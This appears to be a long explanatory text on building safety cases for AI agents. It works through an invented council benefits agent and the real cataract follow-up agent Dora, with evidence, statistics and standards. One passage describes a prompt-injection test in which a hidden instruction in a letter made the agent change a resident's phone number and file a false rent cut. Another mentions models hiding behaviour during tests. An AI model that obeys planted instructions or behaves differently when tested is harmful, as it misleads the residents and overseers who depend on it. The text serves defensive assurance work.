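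Relaxing the filter for dialect would not solve the problem. Sabadin and colleagues point out that lower sensitivity also means less protection for dialect speakers, and an attacker can write in dialect too. The council could send blocked conversations to an officer, although that would add 300 cases a month. It could also rely more on controls that do not depend on wording, such as narrower permissions.

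Changes that make the service easier to use can also make it less safe. A longer time-out helps a disabled resident finish a claim, but it also gives an ex-partner more time to use the open session on a shared computer. An identity check that accepts misspelt names will turn away fewer residents with limited English but admit more impostors. Before releasing any fix, the council should therefore rerun a core set of tests from all three assessments.

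Without results from reliability and fairness tests, security measures tend to accumulate. Herley argues that a new attack can always justify adding a measure, but no observation can prove one unnecessary, since an attack it would have stopped may still come. Reliability and fairness tests at least show the problems a measure causes. If narrower permissions would prevent most of the harm that a filter prevents, the 300 conversations the filter wrongly blocks each month are a good reason to remove it.

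## Building the safety case for an agent that serves the public

The council now has results from three assessments and must decide whether to release the benefits agent. A safety case combines these results into a single argument that the agent is safe enough to use. The widely cited definition in UK Defence Standard 00-56 ties such an argument to one application in one setting, so the council's case will cover only this service.

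### Where safety cases come from

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the 1957 fire at Windscale. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recounts how other industries followed after their own accidents. Offshore oil adopted them after the Piper Alpha platform explosion in 1988, and the railways after the King's Cross escalator fire in 1987 and the Clapham accident in 1988. High-rise housing is the most recent to adopt them, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

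Regulators used to write detailed design rules and check that companies followed them. A company could obey every rule without asking whether its own plant was safe, and the rules tended to lag behind the technology. Under the newer approach, the regulator sets a goal and the company has to show how it meets that goal. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds that the system counts as unsafe until somebody argues convincingly that it is safe. This approach suits AI agents, which have few settled design rules. Engineers still disagree about how well safety cases work, which a later section covers.

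### The parts and how to draw them

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the agent cannot open records outside the resident's own case". Its context is the setting where it is supposed to hold, here the live case system with its current permissions. The evidence might be a test in which an engineer logged in as the agent and tried to open 200 other records. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. In this example, the case system checks every request against the login's permissions, so a forbidden request fails whatever the model does. An assumption is something the author relies on without proving, for instance that only two administrators can change those permissions.

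People building a safety case most often leave out the argument, the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise a published framework for AI cyber risk that attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. The council would make the same mistake if it cited "392 of 400 tasks correct" in support of a claim about attackers without explaining how that result supports the claim.

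Most engineers draw these parts in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a notation developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six main elements.

| Element | Shape | Content |
|---|---|---|
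| Goal | Rectangle | A claim |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the claims below support the claim above |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence |
| Context | Rounded box | The setting, or the meaning of a term |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement the author does not try to prove |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for choosing a claim or strategy |

In the argument diagram, solid-headed arrows show support and hollow-headed ones point to context. The arrows must not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself. An assumption applies to everything beneath it, so a doubtful one near the top weakens the whole case. A hollow diamond marks a claim that nobody has supported yet. SCSC warns that drawing an argument this way does not make it true, but a reader can see which step to challenge.

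### The top claim and the hazards below it

The council's top claim might read: "The benefits agent is acceptably safe for helping adults in the city with housing benefit, in English, Somali or Polish, while an officer is on duty." The context attached to the claim lists the model version, the agent's instructions, tools and permissions, and the operational design domain. It also includes the limits that elected councillors approved, which define "acceptably". If the council later adds a tool or a fourth language, the claim no longer covers the service.

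It would be tempting to split this claim into "secure", "reliable and fair" and "harmless", because the reports already come that way. Each team could then support its own part without anyone showing that tenants keep their homes. The council splits it by hazard instead:

1. A tenant loses, or has to wait for, benefit they are owed because of a change the agent filed.
2. Someone who should not know a resident's address learns it.
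3. An eligible resident does not claim because of what the agent told them.
4. A resident who needs a person cannot reach one.

Four of the six dangers in the council's register are causes of the first hazard: the hidden instruction in a letter, the misread wage, the correctly filed job that suspends a claim, and the hypothetical question filed as fact. Although they have three different owners in the register, the safety case groups them under one safety claim, which fails if any of the four is uncontrolled.

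### One branch in full

Suppose the council has built a "payment hold", as the previous sections suggested. When the agent files a change that would lower or stop a payment, the case system texts the resident and keeps paying the old amount until 14 days have passed and an officer has approved the change. The agent's login cannot switch the hold off. The first branch of the safety case might then look like this, with invented figures.

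- Claim 1: Changes the agent files do not cost tenants benefit they are owed, beyond the councillors' limits.
  - Context: The agent files about 1,000 changes a month that would lower or stop a payment.
  - Context: The limits are no cut without notice and time to reply, and at most 15 wrongful cuts a month.
  - Strategy: Show that the hold works whatever caused the change, then deal with each cause.
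  - Claim 1.1: No payment falls until the resident has had notice and an officer has checked the change.
    - Evidence: A review of the hold's code, and 200 false changes filed with the agent's own login, all of them held.
    - Assumption: Only two named administrators can alter the hold.
  - Claim 1.2: An attacker who tricks the agent cannot cut a payment before the resident has a chance to object.
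    - Security evidence: Testers who took over the agent's login could neither skip the hold nor redirect the notice.
    - Security evidence: None of the last 500 hostile letters produced a false change.
  - Claim 1.3: Ordinary errors cause at most 15 wrongful cuts a month, and no language group suffers a much higher rate.
    - Reliability evidence: The agent got 10 of 500 test changes wrong, and officers caught 60 of 80 planted errors.
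    - Fairness evidence: With the residents' messages in Somali and Polish, it got 11 and 12 of the same 500 wrong.
  - Claim 1.4: Correct changes do not leave tenants without rent money while the council recalculates.
    - Harm evidence: In a replay of 50 past suspensions, the hold kept every payment going.
    - Harm evidence: Twelve tenants read the notice, and all could explain what to do next.

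The argument for claim 1.3 is a short calculation. An error rate of 2% means 20 wrong changes a month, and officers who catch 75% of them miss 5. Both rates are estimates, and at the extremes of their 95% confidence intervals the number missed could be from about 2 to 13, which is still within the limit.

Claims 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 each rest on a different assessment, so none of the three could support this branch alone.

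### When an attack is one cause of the hazard

A tenant loses the same month's rent whether the agent misreads a payslip or a fraudster deceives the agent. An attack is therefore one more cause of the hazard, and a claim that the hazard is under control must also hold during an attack. *Security-informed safety*, from the UK's National Protective Security Authority, takes this view and calls a safety case incomplete and unconvincing if it ignores security.

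In an example from University of York guidance, an attacker who sends false data to the part of an automated vehicle that sets its speed could make the vehicle hit an obstacle that its sensors had detected. The attacker could also misuse a safety feature by triggering the emergency brake in the middle of a junction.

A security finding about the benefits agent might undermine a claim in the case. In an early test, a hidden instruction made the agent change the resident's phone number and then file a false drop in rent. The hold didn't apply to the new phone number because it doesn't lower a payment, so the text about the rent went to the attacker. The security team might have rated a changed phone number as minor on its own. But claim 1.1 is that the resident has had notice, and the finding showed that this was false. The council had to mark claim 1.1 as unsupported, along with claim 1 above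 it.

The council then changed the case system to send each notice to the phone number on file 60 days earlier. This fixed the flaw in claim 1.1 but brought back the second hazard. A resident who has fled a violent partner may have left the old phone behind, and the partner would learn of the move from a text about "your new home". The notice now gives no details, and an officer phones anyone whose file carries a safety warning. Testers attacked the new arrangement before the council restored the claim.

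Attacks also affect how the council can estimate the rate of uncaught errors. For honest mistakes, it can reasonably multiply the agent's error rate by the share of errors that officers miss (0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, or 5 in 1,000 changes). This assumes that whatever misleads the agent doesn't also mislead the officer. A fraudster can write a letter that deceives both, or send hundreds of false changes so that officers check each one in a hurry. The council therefore cannot reuse the 75% catch rate in claim 1.2, so that claim relies on the resident's chance to object.

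Safety and security engineers have usually written separate cases. SCSC's *Security Informed Safety* (2025) notes that there was little guidance on structuring a joint case and sets out a framework for one.

### Limits enforced outside the model

The strongest evidence in the branch concerns the hold, which contains no AI. An engineer can read its code, and it treats the same change the same way every time. The testers also filed their 200 false changes directly, as if an attacker already controlled the model completely, so the result doesn't depend on how well the model resists attack and still applies if the supplier replaces the model. By contrast, the 500 hostile letters show only how this model responded to letters these testers thought of.

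*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of claiming that a system cannot do something. A control-based claim relies on the design around the model. For example, a system with no network connection cannot send data out. An intrinsic claim relies on the model's own behaviour, such as a trained habit of refusing. If a separate filter does the refusing, the claim is control-based. A control-based claim follows from the design, provided the design is as described, while an intrinsic claim generalises from tests.

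Engineers in other fields also prefer to argue from design. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, and that the absence of crashes in test flights is only part of the evidence. Habli and colleagues describe a drone that uses an AI component to stabilise its flight and an ordinary monitor to block unexpectedly large changes of direction. Such a monitor can reduce how much the engineers have to prove about the AI.

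*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single check outside the model isn't enough either, because the facts needed to judge an action become available at different times. In its example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms in a care home. Software can compare the plan with the rules before the robot moves, but only a check of the building that day can reveal that one room is closed for a clinical procedure. Safe speed and distance depend on what happens while the robot is moving. The paper therefore calls for a separate check at each stage.

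The benefits agent has similar stages. The council can check a request against policy before the agent opens any record. The agent may then find a safety warning in the record, and the case system cannot confirm that it saved the whole change until after the write. The paper maintains that three layers are strictly the minimum, but for office software, whether that is true matters less than the point about timing.

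These guarantees are still probabilities. If the three checks hold with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the chance that all of them hold is at least

*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2,

even if their failures are related. Three checks that each hold 99% of the time give at least 97%. For 1,000 changes a month, that still allows up to 30 in which some check fails.

Outside limits have weaknesses too. An administrator can configure them wrongly, as happened in the tests where an internet connection was left open by mistake. They also can't stop harm from actions the agent is allowed to take, such as giving a wrong answer about the income limit. Human approval is weaker than a permission because the software can hold a change until an officer approves it but can't ensure that the officer reads it. In the council's case, the required wait is a design limit, but the officers' 75% catch rate is observed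 behaviour, like the model's.

The argument about the third hazard therefore has to rely mostly on behavioural evidence, since restricting the agent's permissions cannot stop it from writing a misleading sentence. The council should expect to be less sure of that part of the argument and say so in the safety case.

### Defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of the case. Under the definition used by fortiss, a German research institute, a defeater in GSN can challenge any element, including an assumption or the choice of strategy. Writing defeaters down makes the authors look for weaknesses before a reviewer does. The council's list for the first branch might include these defeaters.

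| Defeater | Target | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Officers caught 80% of planted errors when they checked 3,000 changes a month, but the hold adds 1,000 | Claim 1.3 | Answered: the council repeated the test with 4,000 changes and now uses the new result, 75% |
| Nobody tested false instructions planted in the agent's memory | Claim 1.2 | Answered: the first release keeps no memory between conversations |
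| Tests of 500 changes could miss a modest gap between languages | Claim 1.3 | Accepted: a Somali-speaking officer checks held changes from Somali conversations |
| An attacker could take over the program that reads scanned letters | Claim 1.2 | Open: the supplier has not yet allowed a test |
| The list of hazards may be incomplete | Split of the top claim | Accepted: tenants and advisers have searched for gaps, and the release starts in one district |

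The council answered the first defeater with new evidence and the second with a design change. It could also narrow a claim, for example by removing Polish from the top claim if the Polish tests were too weak. Accepting a defeater means the doubt remains and a named person has decided to tolerate it.

The open defeater is less serious than it looks because the hold would still catch a payment cut based on false figures. The safety case has to include that argument, though, and somebody should check whether the same program could also affect the notice.

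The last defeater will always remain. Lee and colleagues explain that traditional safety cases list hazards before a system goes into operation, but some capabilities and failures of AI systems appear only in realistic testing or use. The council therefore has to update the case as it learns more.

### The remaining risk and who accepts it

The case should state the risk that remains after the council has answered what it can, in words that a councillor or a tenant can follow: "We expect about 5 tenants a month to have a payment wrongly cut despite notice and an officer's check. The true number could be between 2 and 13." Feakins and colleagues use the term "risk owner" for the person who decides whether to accept such a risk or spend more on reducing it. For the benefits agent, this could be the council's chief executive, with a tenants' representative who must also agree. The US military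 standard likewise requires users to agree when a risk is serious or high.

The risk owner needs a test for when to stop adding safety measures. In Britain it is usually ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". *ALARP "at a glance"*, from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, takes the test from a 1949 court case, Edwards v. National Coal Board. An organisation must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Spending £1 million would be grossly disproportionate if it spared five workers bruised knees, but not if it prevented an explosion that could kill 150 people.

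Where good practice exists, an organisation normally meets the test by following it. For a new technology, HSE expects organisations to follow good practice as far as it goes and then ask what more they could do. For the council, a second officer could check each held change, at a cost of £70,000 a year. If that officer also caught 75% of errors, the check would prevent about 45 of the 60 wrongful cuts expected in a year, at roughly £1,560 each. (The real number would be lower, since two officers tend to miss the same things.)

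If the council values the harm of a wrongful cut at £1,000, the benefit is £45,000. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the measure because it costs more than that. Under ALARP the council would probably have to adopt it, because a cost about one and a half times the benefit is hard to call grossly disproportionate. No fixed ratio defines gross disproportion, and the larger the initial risk, the more an organisation must be willing to spend.

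The weakest part of this argument is the £1,000 assigned to each wrongful cut. At £300, the same check would cost about five times its benefit, and the council might reasonably refuse it. HSE admits that risk and sacrifice are not usually measured in the same units. The test was also written for risks to health and safety, which are easier to count than some of the harms an agent can do.

ALARP is especially hard to apply to unfair treatment. Suppose £20,000 would prevent 40 errors a year among English speakers, or 15 among Somali speakers. That is £500 per error in English and about £1,330 in Somali, mainly because fewer people write in Somali. Measures that help a small group will often look expensive, so a council that applied ALARP to each measure separately could leave minorities with the worst service and still satisfy it. ALARP also doesn't determine whether a gap in service is lawful,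 because the Equality Act has its own test.

Lost trust may be even harder to measure. One widely reported eviction could persuade thousands of people not to claim, and nobody can put a sensible monetary value on that beforehand. HSE says that some decisions, particularly about high hazards, should also take account of how the public feels about a risk, but this gives the council no figure to use.

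The council can keep fairness and trust out of the cost calculation by having councillors set fixed limits for them, such as a maximum gap in failure rates between groups or a minimum share of residents who would use the agent again. Within those limits, the council then reduces the remaining risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

### What the BIG argument adds

A safety case built from hazards can show that harm is rare without addressing who suffers it. The BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument, by Habli and colleagues, addresses this in an ethics argument at the top layer of the safety case. The ethics argument rests on one or more arguments about the safety of whole systems, and each of those rests on arguments about the AI models inside the system.

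The ethics argument uses four principles from medical ethics (do good, do no harm, respect people's autonomy, and be just), supported by transparency. Its central claim is that benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are shared fairly among everyone affected. The supporting claims include that no group bears only risk while others benefit, and that the system does not entrench existing inequalities.

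The benefits agent could fail the first of these even with only five wrongful cuts a month. Residents who type easily in English get answers in minutes, but people who can only telephone gain nothing, and they wait longer if the council reduces telephone staff. The council would have to keep the telephone team fully staffed or explain to those callers why the change is fair to them.

The layers also let a reader trace a harm down to a technical decision. In one example from the paper, a model recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A sudden change in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure can injure the patient. From one dose to the next, clinicians made such a change 3% of the time, while the model recommended one 35% of the time. After the developers penalized sudden dose changes during training and altered the model's inputs, its rate fell to 8%.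 That is still well above the clinicians' rate, so somebody still has to judge the remaining risk.

The BIG argument is less helpful for turning a principle into a testable requirement. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that few practical methods exist for doing this and call for more case studies. The council's limits on waiting times and failure rates are one attempt to write such requirements.

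### What the reusable templates add

Lee and colleagues, mostly at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, reviewed 112 studies and sorted the claims, arguments and evidence that safety cases use. Someone writing a safety case can use the templates they published in January 2026 to check whether the evidence for an individual claim suits that type of claim.

They describe three kinds of claim besides those about what a system cannot do: absolute claims ("acceptably safe"), constrained claims, which hold only under stated conditions, and marginal claims, which compare the system with another. The council's top claim is constrained. Its requirement that residents who use the agent give up no more often than people who telephone is a marginal claim, so it needs evidence from both services. Four longer patterns deal with common problems: risks that appear only during evaluation, tasks with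 no agreed right answer, systems that keep changing, and decisions based on several thresholds.

A government pilot illustrates one safety-case pattern. Two people normally score each bid for a public contract, and the pilot replaced one of them with an AI system built on GPT-4o. Because bids have no "correct" score, the claim was only that a person and the AI together did no worse than two people. On 200 synthetic bids, inconsistency between reviewers was 2.8% with the AI and 3.0% without it, both below the 5% limit. The paper concludes that the government can safely adopt the AI reviewer.

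The evidence is too thin for that conclusion. If inconsistency means the share of bids on which reviewers disagreed, the difference is less than one bid in 200, and the 95% confidence interval around six disagreements runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%, with its upper end above the limit. Agreement is also a poor measure of fairness, since two reviewers can agree and both be unfair to small suppliers. The review found that many comparative claims are made without establishing whether the baseline system was safe. The templates show which evidence a claim needs, but someone still has to judge whether there is enough of it.

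### Cases for whole models

AI developers have begun to propose safety cases too, but for a model that millions of people may use for almost anything. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems. They treat the risk as unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is 1 in 10 million or more. Nobody can measure such a rate by testing, so they argue that the model is not capable enough to cause that much harm even if it tried. For more capable models, a developer would have to argue that safeguards work or that the model will not misuse its abilities.

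| | Benefits agent | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The deployer | The developer |
| Setting | One service with known users and tools | Open-ended use by many people |
| Harms | Lost rent, disclosed addresses, unequal service | Catastrophes such as mass-casualty weapons |
| Main argument | Each hazard is under control in this service | The model cannot or will not cause a catastrophe |
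| Frequency of harm | Often enough to count | Too rare to measure |

Feakins and colleagues criticise the developers' approach for concentrating on the moment of release. In established industries, a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired, whereas under many AI proposals developers test a finished model and report that they found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues also question the focus on catastrophe. A model that pursues a badly specified goal is a known hazard, and it is unclear why that should count only once the damage reaches billions of dollars, a threshold that a wrongly cut housing benefit would never reach.

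The two kinds of case can still support each other. Habli and colleagues note that some abilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests, are worrying in any setting, and the developer is better placed than a council to look for them. The council could cite the developer's evidence about hidden behaviour where its own case assumes that the agent behaves in service as it did in testing. It should record which model version the evidence covers. It should not use the developer's case as direct support for its own top claim, because that case contains no evidence about payslips, officers or rent.

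## A safety-critical example: a telephone agent that checks patients after cataract surgery

Unlike the invented benefits agent, Dora is a real product, made by the Oxford company Ufonia. Hospitals in England already use it to telephone patients after cataract surgery, which replaces the clouded lens of an eye, and its mistakes could cause patients to lose their sight. By July 2025 it had conducted more than 60,000 NHS appointments, according to Moorfields Eye Hospital's *AI Trial Expands Patient Access with Multilingual Clinical Consultations*. Researchers have published enough about Dora for an outsider to compare the evidence on its security, reliability, fairness and potential for harm.

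### What happens on a call

Hospital staff book a call with the patient, usually for three to four weeks after the operation, and the patient answers on an ordinary phone. Dora checks the patient's identity, then asks about redness, pain, vision problems, flashing lights and floaters (specks that drift across the field of view). In a sample call that Larkin quotes in a magazine for eye surgeons, a patient reports redness "just in the corner", and Dora asks whether the rest of the eye is white. Patients can also ask when they may drive, swim or stop their eye drops, according to the plan for the main clinical study, *Safety and Acceptability of a Natural Language Artificial Intelligence Assistant*.

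Machine-learning programs transcribe the patient's speech and classify the answers, but they don't decide what happens next. The English version follows a rule-based dialogue, as Sevgi, Ong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients*. A fixed algorithm then recommends discharge or review, and it always gives the same recommendation for the same recorded answers.

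A clinician phones patients whom Dora recommends for review or whose calls it couldn't finish. Accounts differ on whether a clinician also checks the discharges. Sevgi and colleagues describe clinicians reviewing Dora's reports, whereas the main clinical study assumed that no clinician would assess discharged patients further. Reviewing the reports may protect patients less than it seems to, because a clinician who reads "no pain" can't tell whether Dora misheard the patient.

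### The clinical study

Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2024) tested the first version, Dora R1, in *Accuracy and safety of an autonomous artificial intelligence clinical assistant*. They recruited 225 patients at hospitals in London and Oxford between September 2021 and January 2022, and analysed 202. An ophthalmologist (eye doctor) listened to each call live and could take over. The doctor also decided whether the patient needed review, without seeing Dora's decision. Dora completed 195 of the 202 calls on its own.

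| | Doctor: review | Doctor: discharge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora: review | 60 | 18 | 78 |
| Dora: discharge | 4 | 113 | 117 |
| Total | 64 | 131 | 195 |

Dora flagged 60 of the 64 patients who needed review (94% sensitivity) and discharged 113 of the 131 who did not (86% specificity). A clinician phoned the four patients whom only Dora had discharged, and none needed further review. Most disagreements came from misheard or misunderstood answers, such as "no, yes".

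These percentages measure agreement with one doctor who heard the same call. Of the 117 patients whom Dora discharged, 11 later had an unexpected change in their care, such as an extra eye drop, and the supervising doctor had discharged all 11 as well. Most had mild signs of inflammation without symptoms, which doctors found at scheduled examinations. Neither Dora nor a doctor can detect a problem over the telephone if the patient hasn't noticed it. In a Dutch study led by Wanten (2025), *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation*, examinations four weeks after surgery also revealed problems in four patients without symptoms, which both Dora and the clinician reviewing the calls had missed.

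Another weakness is that both supervising doctors later joined Ufonia, although they didn't know Dora's decisions when they made their own, and public bodies funded the work. The accuracy figures for single symptoms also leave out unusable answers. Of 995 possible symptom assessments, Dora had no usable answer for 47, while the doctors, listening to the same patients, had none for 10.

Patients also complete a smaller share of calls in routine use. *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) cites a review of 1,015 consecutive calls in which 742 patients (73%) answered and completed the call. The study's 96.5% completion rate excludes 12 recruits who never picked up. A hospital therefore needs a plan for the roughly one in four patients whom Dora does not assess.

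### What 60 out of 64 means for missed complications

The 94% is an estimate from 64 patients. A standard 95% confidence interval contains every sensitivity that would make a result of 60 out of 64 reasonably likely. The lower end is the value of *s* at which Dora would have only a 2.5% chance of catching 60 or more:

Σ C(64, *x*) *s*^*x* (1 − *s*)^(64 − *x*) = 0.025, summed over *x* = 60 to 64.

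This gives a lower end of *s* ≈ 84.8%, and the matching calculation for 60 or fewer gives an upper end of 98.3%. Dora's true miss rate could therefore be from about 2% to 15%. In 1,000 completed calls, about 328 patients would need review by the doctors' standard. Dora would miss about 21 of them on the central estimate, and between 6 and 50 across the interval.

Most of those patients would not have a complication. Of the 64 whom the doctors wanted to review, only 23 still needed an in-person examination after a clinician phoned them. Dora missed four of the 64, but none of those four needed further review, so it had flagged all 23. By the exact form of the rule of three, that result is still compatible with a miss rate of 12%, or about 14 patients in 1,000 calls.

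The results for single symptoms are based on even fewer cases. Dora detected 8 of 12 vision problems. Meinert and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no question made it hard for patients to describe subtle changes, and Ufonia has since updated that part of the conversation. Dora's sensitivity for redness and pain was 100%, but the published confidence intervals show that only two patients had significant redness and only seven had significant pain. For redness, the interval runs from 16% to 100%.

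The study provides no direct evidence about the most dangerous complications, because none of its patients had endophthalmitis (an infection inside the eye) or a detached retina, both of which can cause blindness. These may be easier to detect than mild inflammation because their symptoms can be more dramatic, but the study didn't test this. If a complication affects one patient in 1,000, a study of 195 patients has only an 18% chance of including at least one case. Dora's routine calls would be a better source of evidence. If half of the 60,000 appointments were follow-ups after cataract surgery, about 30 of those patients would have had the complication at that rate, and researchers could check hospital records to see what Dora had recommended for each.

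*Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care*, a review of the field, rates the 2024 study as the strongest clinical evidence on AI follow-up after cataract surgery, but finds too little evidence to replace conventional visits everywhere. That seems right, although the case for replacing a clinician's routine phone call is stronger than for replacing an examination.

### The ethics assurance case

Kaas and colleagues, from the University of York and Ufonia, used the structure of a safety case to argue about whether using Dora is ethically acceptable. Habli and colleagues later placed this kind of argument at the top of the BIG argument.

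The top claim is that using Dora for its intended purpose in its intended setting is ethically acceptable. Kaas and colleagues take this to mean that nobody affected could reasonably object, an idea from the philosophers John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon. The claim rests on the same four principles as the BIG argument, again supported by transparency.

| Principle | Claim about Dora | Example of a finding |
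|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | It benefits the people affected | Patients avoid travel, but benefits to clinicians depend on how hospitals use the time saved |
| Non-maleficence | It causes no unjustified harm | Trainee doctors may lose practice in routine calls |
| Autonomy | It doesn't unduly limit people's choices | Individual clinicians generally have no say in its use |
| Justice | Benefits, risks and limits on autonomy are fairly shared | Patients who need extra support may get worse care |
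| Transparency | People can see and check the evidence and assumptions | The team had assumed that consistent calls lead to better health |

The team worked through these claims in four workshops. They listed the benefits, risks and limits on autonomy for each group in separate tables, then used the tables to judge fairness. They checked for one-sided risk and entrenched inequalities, as in the BIG argument. They also asked whether anyone takes a risk for very little benefit without compensation, or has their autonomy unduly limited. They discussed changes that would make the arrangement fairer, such as letting patients choose a human caller.

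The most useful finding was that Dora could harm clinicians. If it takes all the easy calls, clinicians see only difficult cases and may burn out sooner. They may also become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they have little control over. Patients who can't use Dora don't get the quick call, but they may still benefit if it frees staff to see them earlier.

A clinical safety case would leave out much of this. Shahidipour (2026), a regulatory specialist at NHS England, explains in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* that England's standard for makers of health software covers only clinical risk to patients. A safety case written to that standard need not cover whether Dora does any good, whether doctors can refuse to use it, or who benefits.

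The ethics case remains unfinished. Three of its six authors worked for Ufonia, and the team had not yet involved patient representatives, frontline clinicians, managers or regulators. This is a serious gap because the case argues that nobody affected could reasonably object. The team found no clearly unacceptable combination of risk and benefit, but this assumes that the limits on autonomy are not "undue", which they left open. They also acknowledge that there is no common scale for comparing, say, a patient's health with a doctor's professional skill.

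### England's clinical safety standards

NHS England has two standards for managing clinical risk in health software. DCB0129 applies to the maker (here Ufonia), and DCB0160 applies to the organisation using the software (here a hospital). Each organisation must keep a hazard log of how the software could harm patients and what controls reduce the risk. Each must also write a clinical safety case report and appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician responsible for this work. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a set of requirements for suppliers, requires the maker's documents to be good enough for the hospital to make its own risk assessment.

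The hospital can't simply adopt the maker's case, because some hazards arise only in the hospital. Ufonia can test how often Dora mishears "pain", but it can't ensure that a nurse calls the patient back. On the study's figures, 1,000 completed calls would produce 400 recommendations for review. If the hospital has staff for only 250 callbacks, 150 patients will wait, however accurate Dora is.

Kaas and colleagues report that Ufonia used failure modes and effects analysis to identify risks to patients. Khlaaf's objection to that method applies to Dora's speech recognition, whose errors are unlikely to be spread evenly across calls, because an accent it can't recognize may cause the same mistake every time.

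The current versions of both standards date from 2018. One NHS England page for developers calls compliance "legally required", but NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says more precisely that health and care bodies must "have regard to" them. Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 allow stronger duties, including for IT suppliers, and future versions of the standards are likely to use these powers. Focus groups for the review found that the standards lack adequate rules for AI and that checks on compliance are too weak. According to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards*, a public consultation on revising the standards ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026.

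Dora is also a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk class, and the rules for such devices are changing. In September 2026 the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, published *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 44 recommendations and is introducing monitoring of AI devices throughout their use.

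### Which assessment has the least evidence

| Assessment | Published evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Security testing | No attack tests in any of these studies | Fake calls, stolen patient data, deliberate manipulation |
| Reliability assurance | 195 calls checked against a doctor, 1,015 routine calls, the Dutch study | Rare, serious complications |
| Fairness assurance | Usability scores by group, a focus group of Turkish speakers | Accuracy for different groups |
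| Harm evaluation | 20 patient interviews, four ethics workshops | Effects on staff and on patients' later decisions |

Security has the least evidence. Ufonia and its customers may have tested Dora privately, but a hospital can't rely on results it hasn't seen. A fraudster might imitate Dora to collect personal details, since patients expect an automated voice to check who they are. This threat is more realistic than an attacker tricking Dora about an eye, which would bring little gain. Turkish speakers whom Sevgi and colleagues consulted raised the worry about impersonation themselves, and suggested that Dora could prove its identity by giving the patient's name and hospital number, or that the hospital could issue a PIN in advance. A PIN that Dora reads out would be safer, because a hospital number would disclose information to anyone who picked up the phone.

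Evidence on fairness is also limited. The 2024 study excluded people with hearing impairments or cognitive difficulties and people who didn't speak fluent English, which removed 60 people at the final stage of screening alone. About 80% of the participants were white. Meinert and colleagues compared usability scores across groups but didn't report accuracy by group. If patients from other ethnic groups needed review as often as white patients, they would have made up only about 13 of the 64 who needed it, too few for a useful comparison.

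The evidence of harm comes mostly from interviews and workshops, which can reveal a harm without showing how common it is. One autistic participant was "extremely distressed" by the call because it gave no opportunity to ask relevant questions. The researchers learned of this only because the participant contacted them. Their random selection of interviewees would probably have missed the case. The studies also didn't measure whether patients whom Dora correctly discharges take longer to report a new symptom that appears a week later. Such false reassurance could harm a patient even if Dora made no error on the call.

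### The multilingual version and the older evidence

In July 2025, Moorfields Eye Hospital in London announced a trial of Dora in ten languages other than English, including Polish, Bengali and Spanish. The trial involves 800 patients, who each get a call in their preferred language before their usual in-person appointment. York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy is helping to develop the safety framework. In July 2026, Sevgi and colleagues still described the trial as forthcoming.

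The trial version replaces the scripted dialogue with a large language model, which checks the patient's identity, gathers symptoms, answers questions and summarises the medical information. The fixed algorithm then makes the recommendation as before, and clinicians oversee the result.

Some of the older evidence still applies. If Ufonia leaves the algorithm unchanged, engineers can confirm that it gives the same recommendation for the same recorded symptoms. If the five answers were yes or no, there would be only 32 combinations to check. The finding that telephone calls miss problems that cause no symptoms also holds, since it doesn't depend on which software makes the call.

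The 94% sensitivity doesn't carry over to the new version, because it covers the whole path from the patient's words to the recommendation, and most of that path has changed. If a Polish speaker describes a shadow at the edge of her vision and the model records "no vision problems", the algorithm will correctly apply its rule to a false answer. The results on acceptability don't transfer either, because they came from fluent English speakers who had a different kind of conversation with the agent.

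Open conversation also introduces a hazard that the algorithm can't control. A patient might ask whether flashing lights are normal, and the model might wrongly say yes. *When Patients Cut In* (2026), a paper on patients who interrupt clinical agents, includes instructions for a Dora model to answer only from supplied passages about recovery. As with the benefits agent, such an instruction is weaker than a design limit. Security tests also become more important, since callers could now attempt prompt injection.

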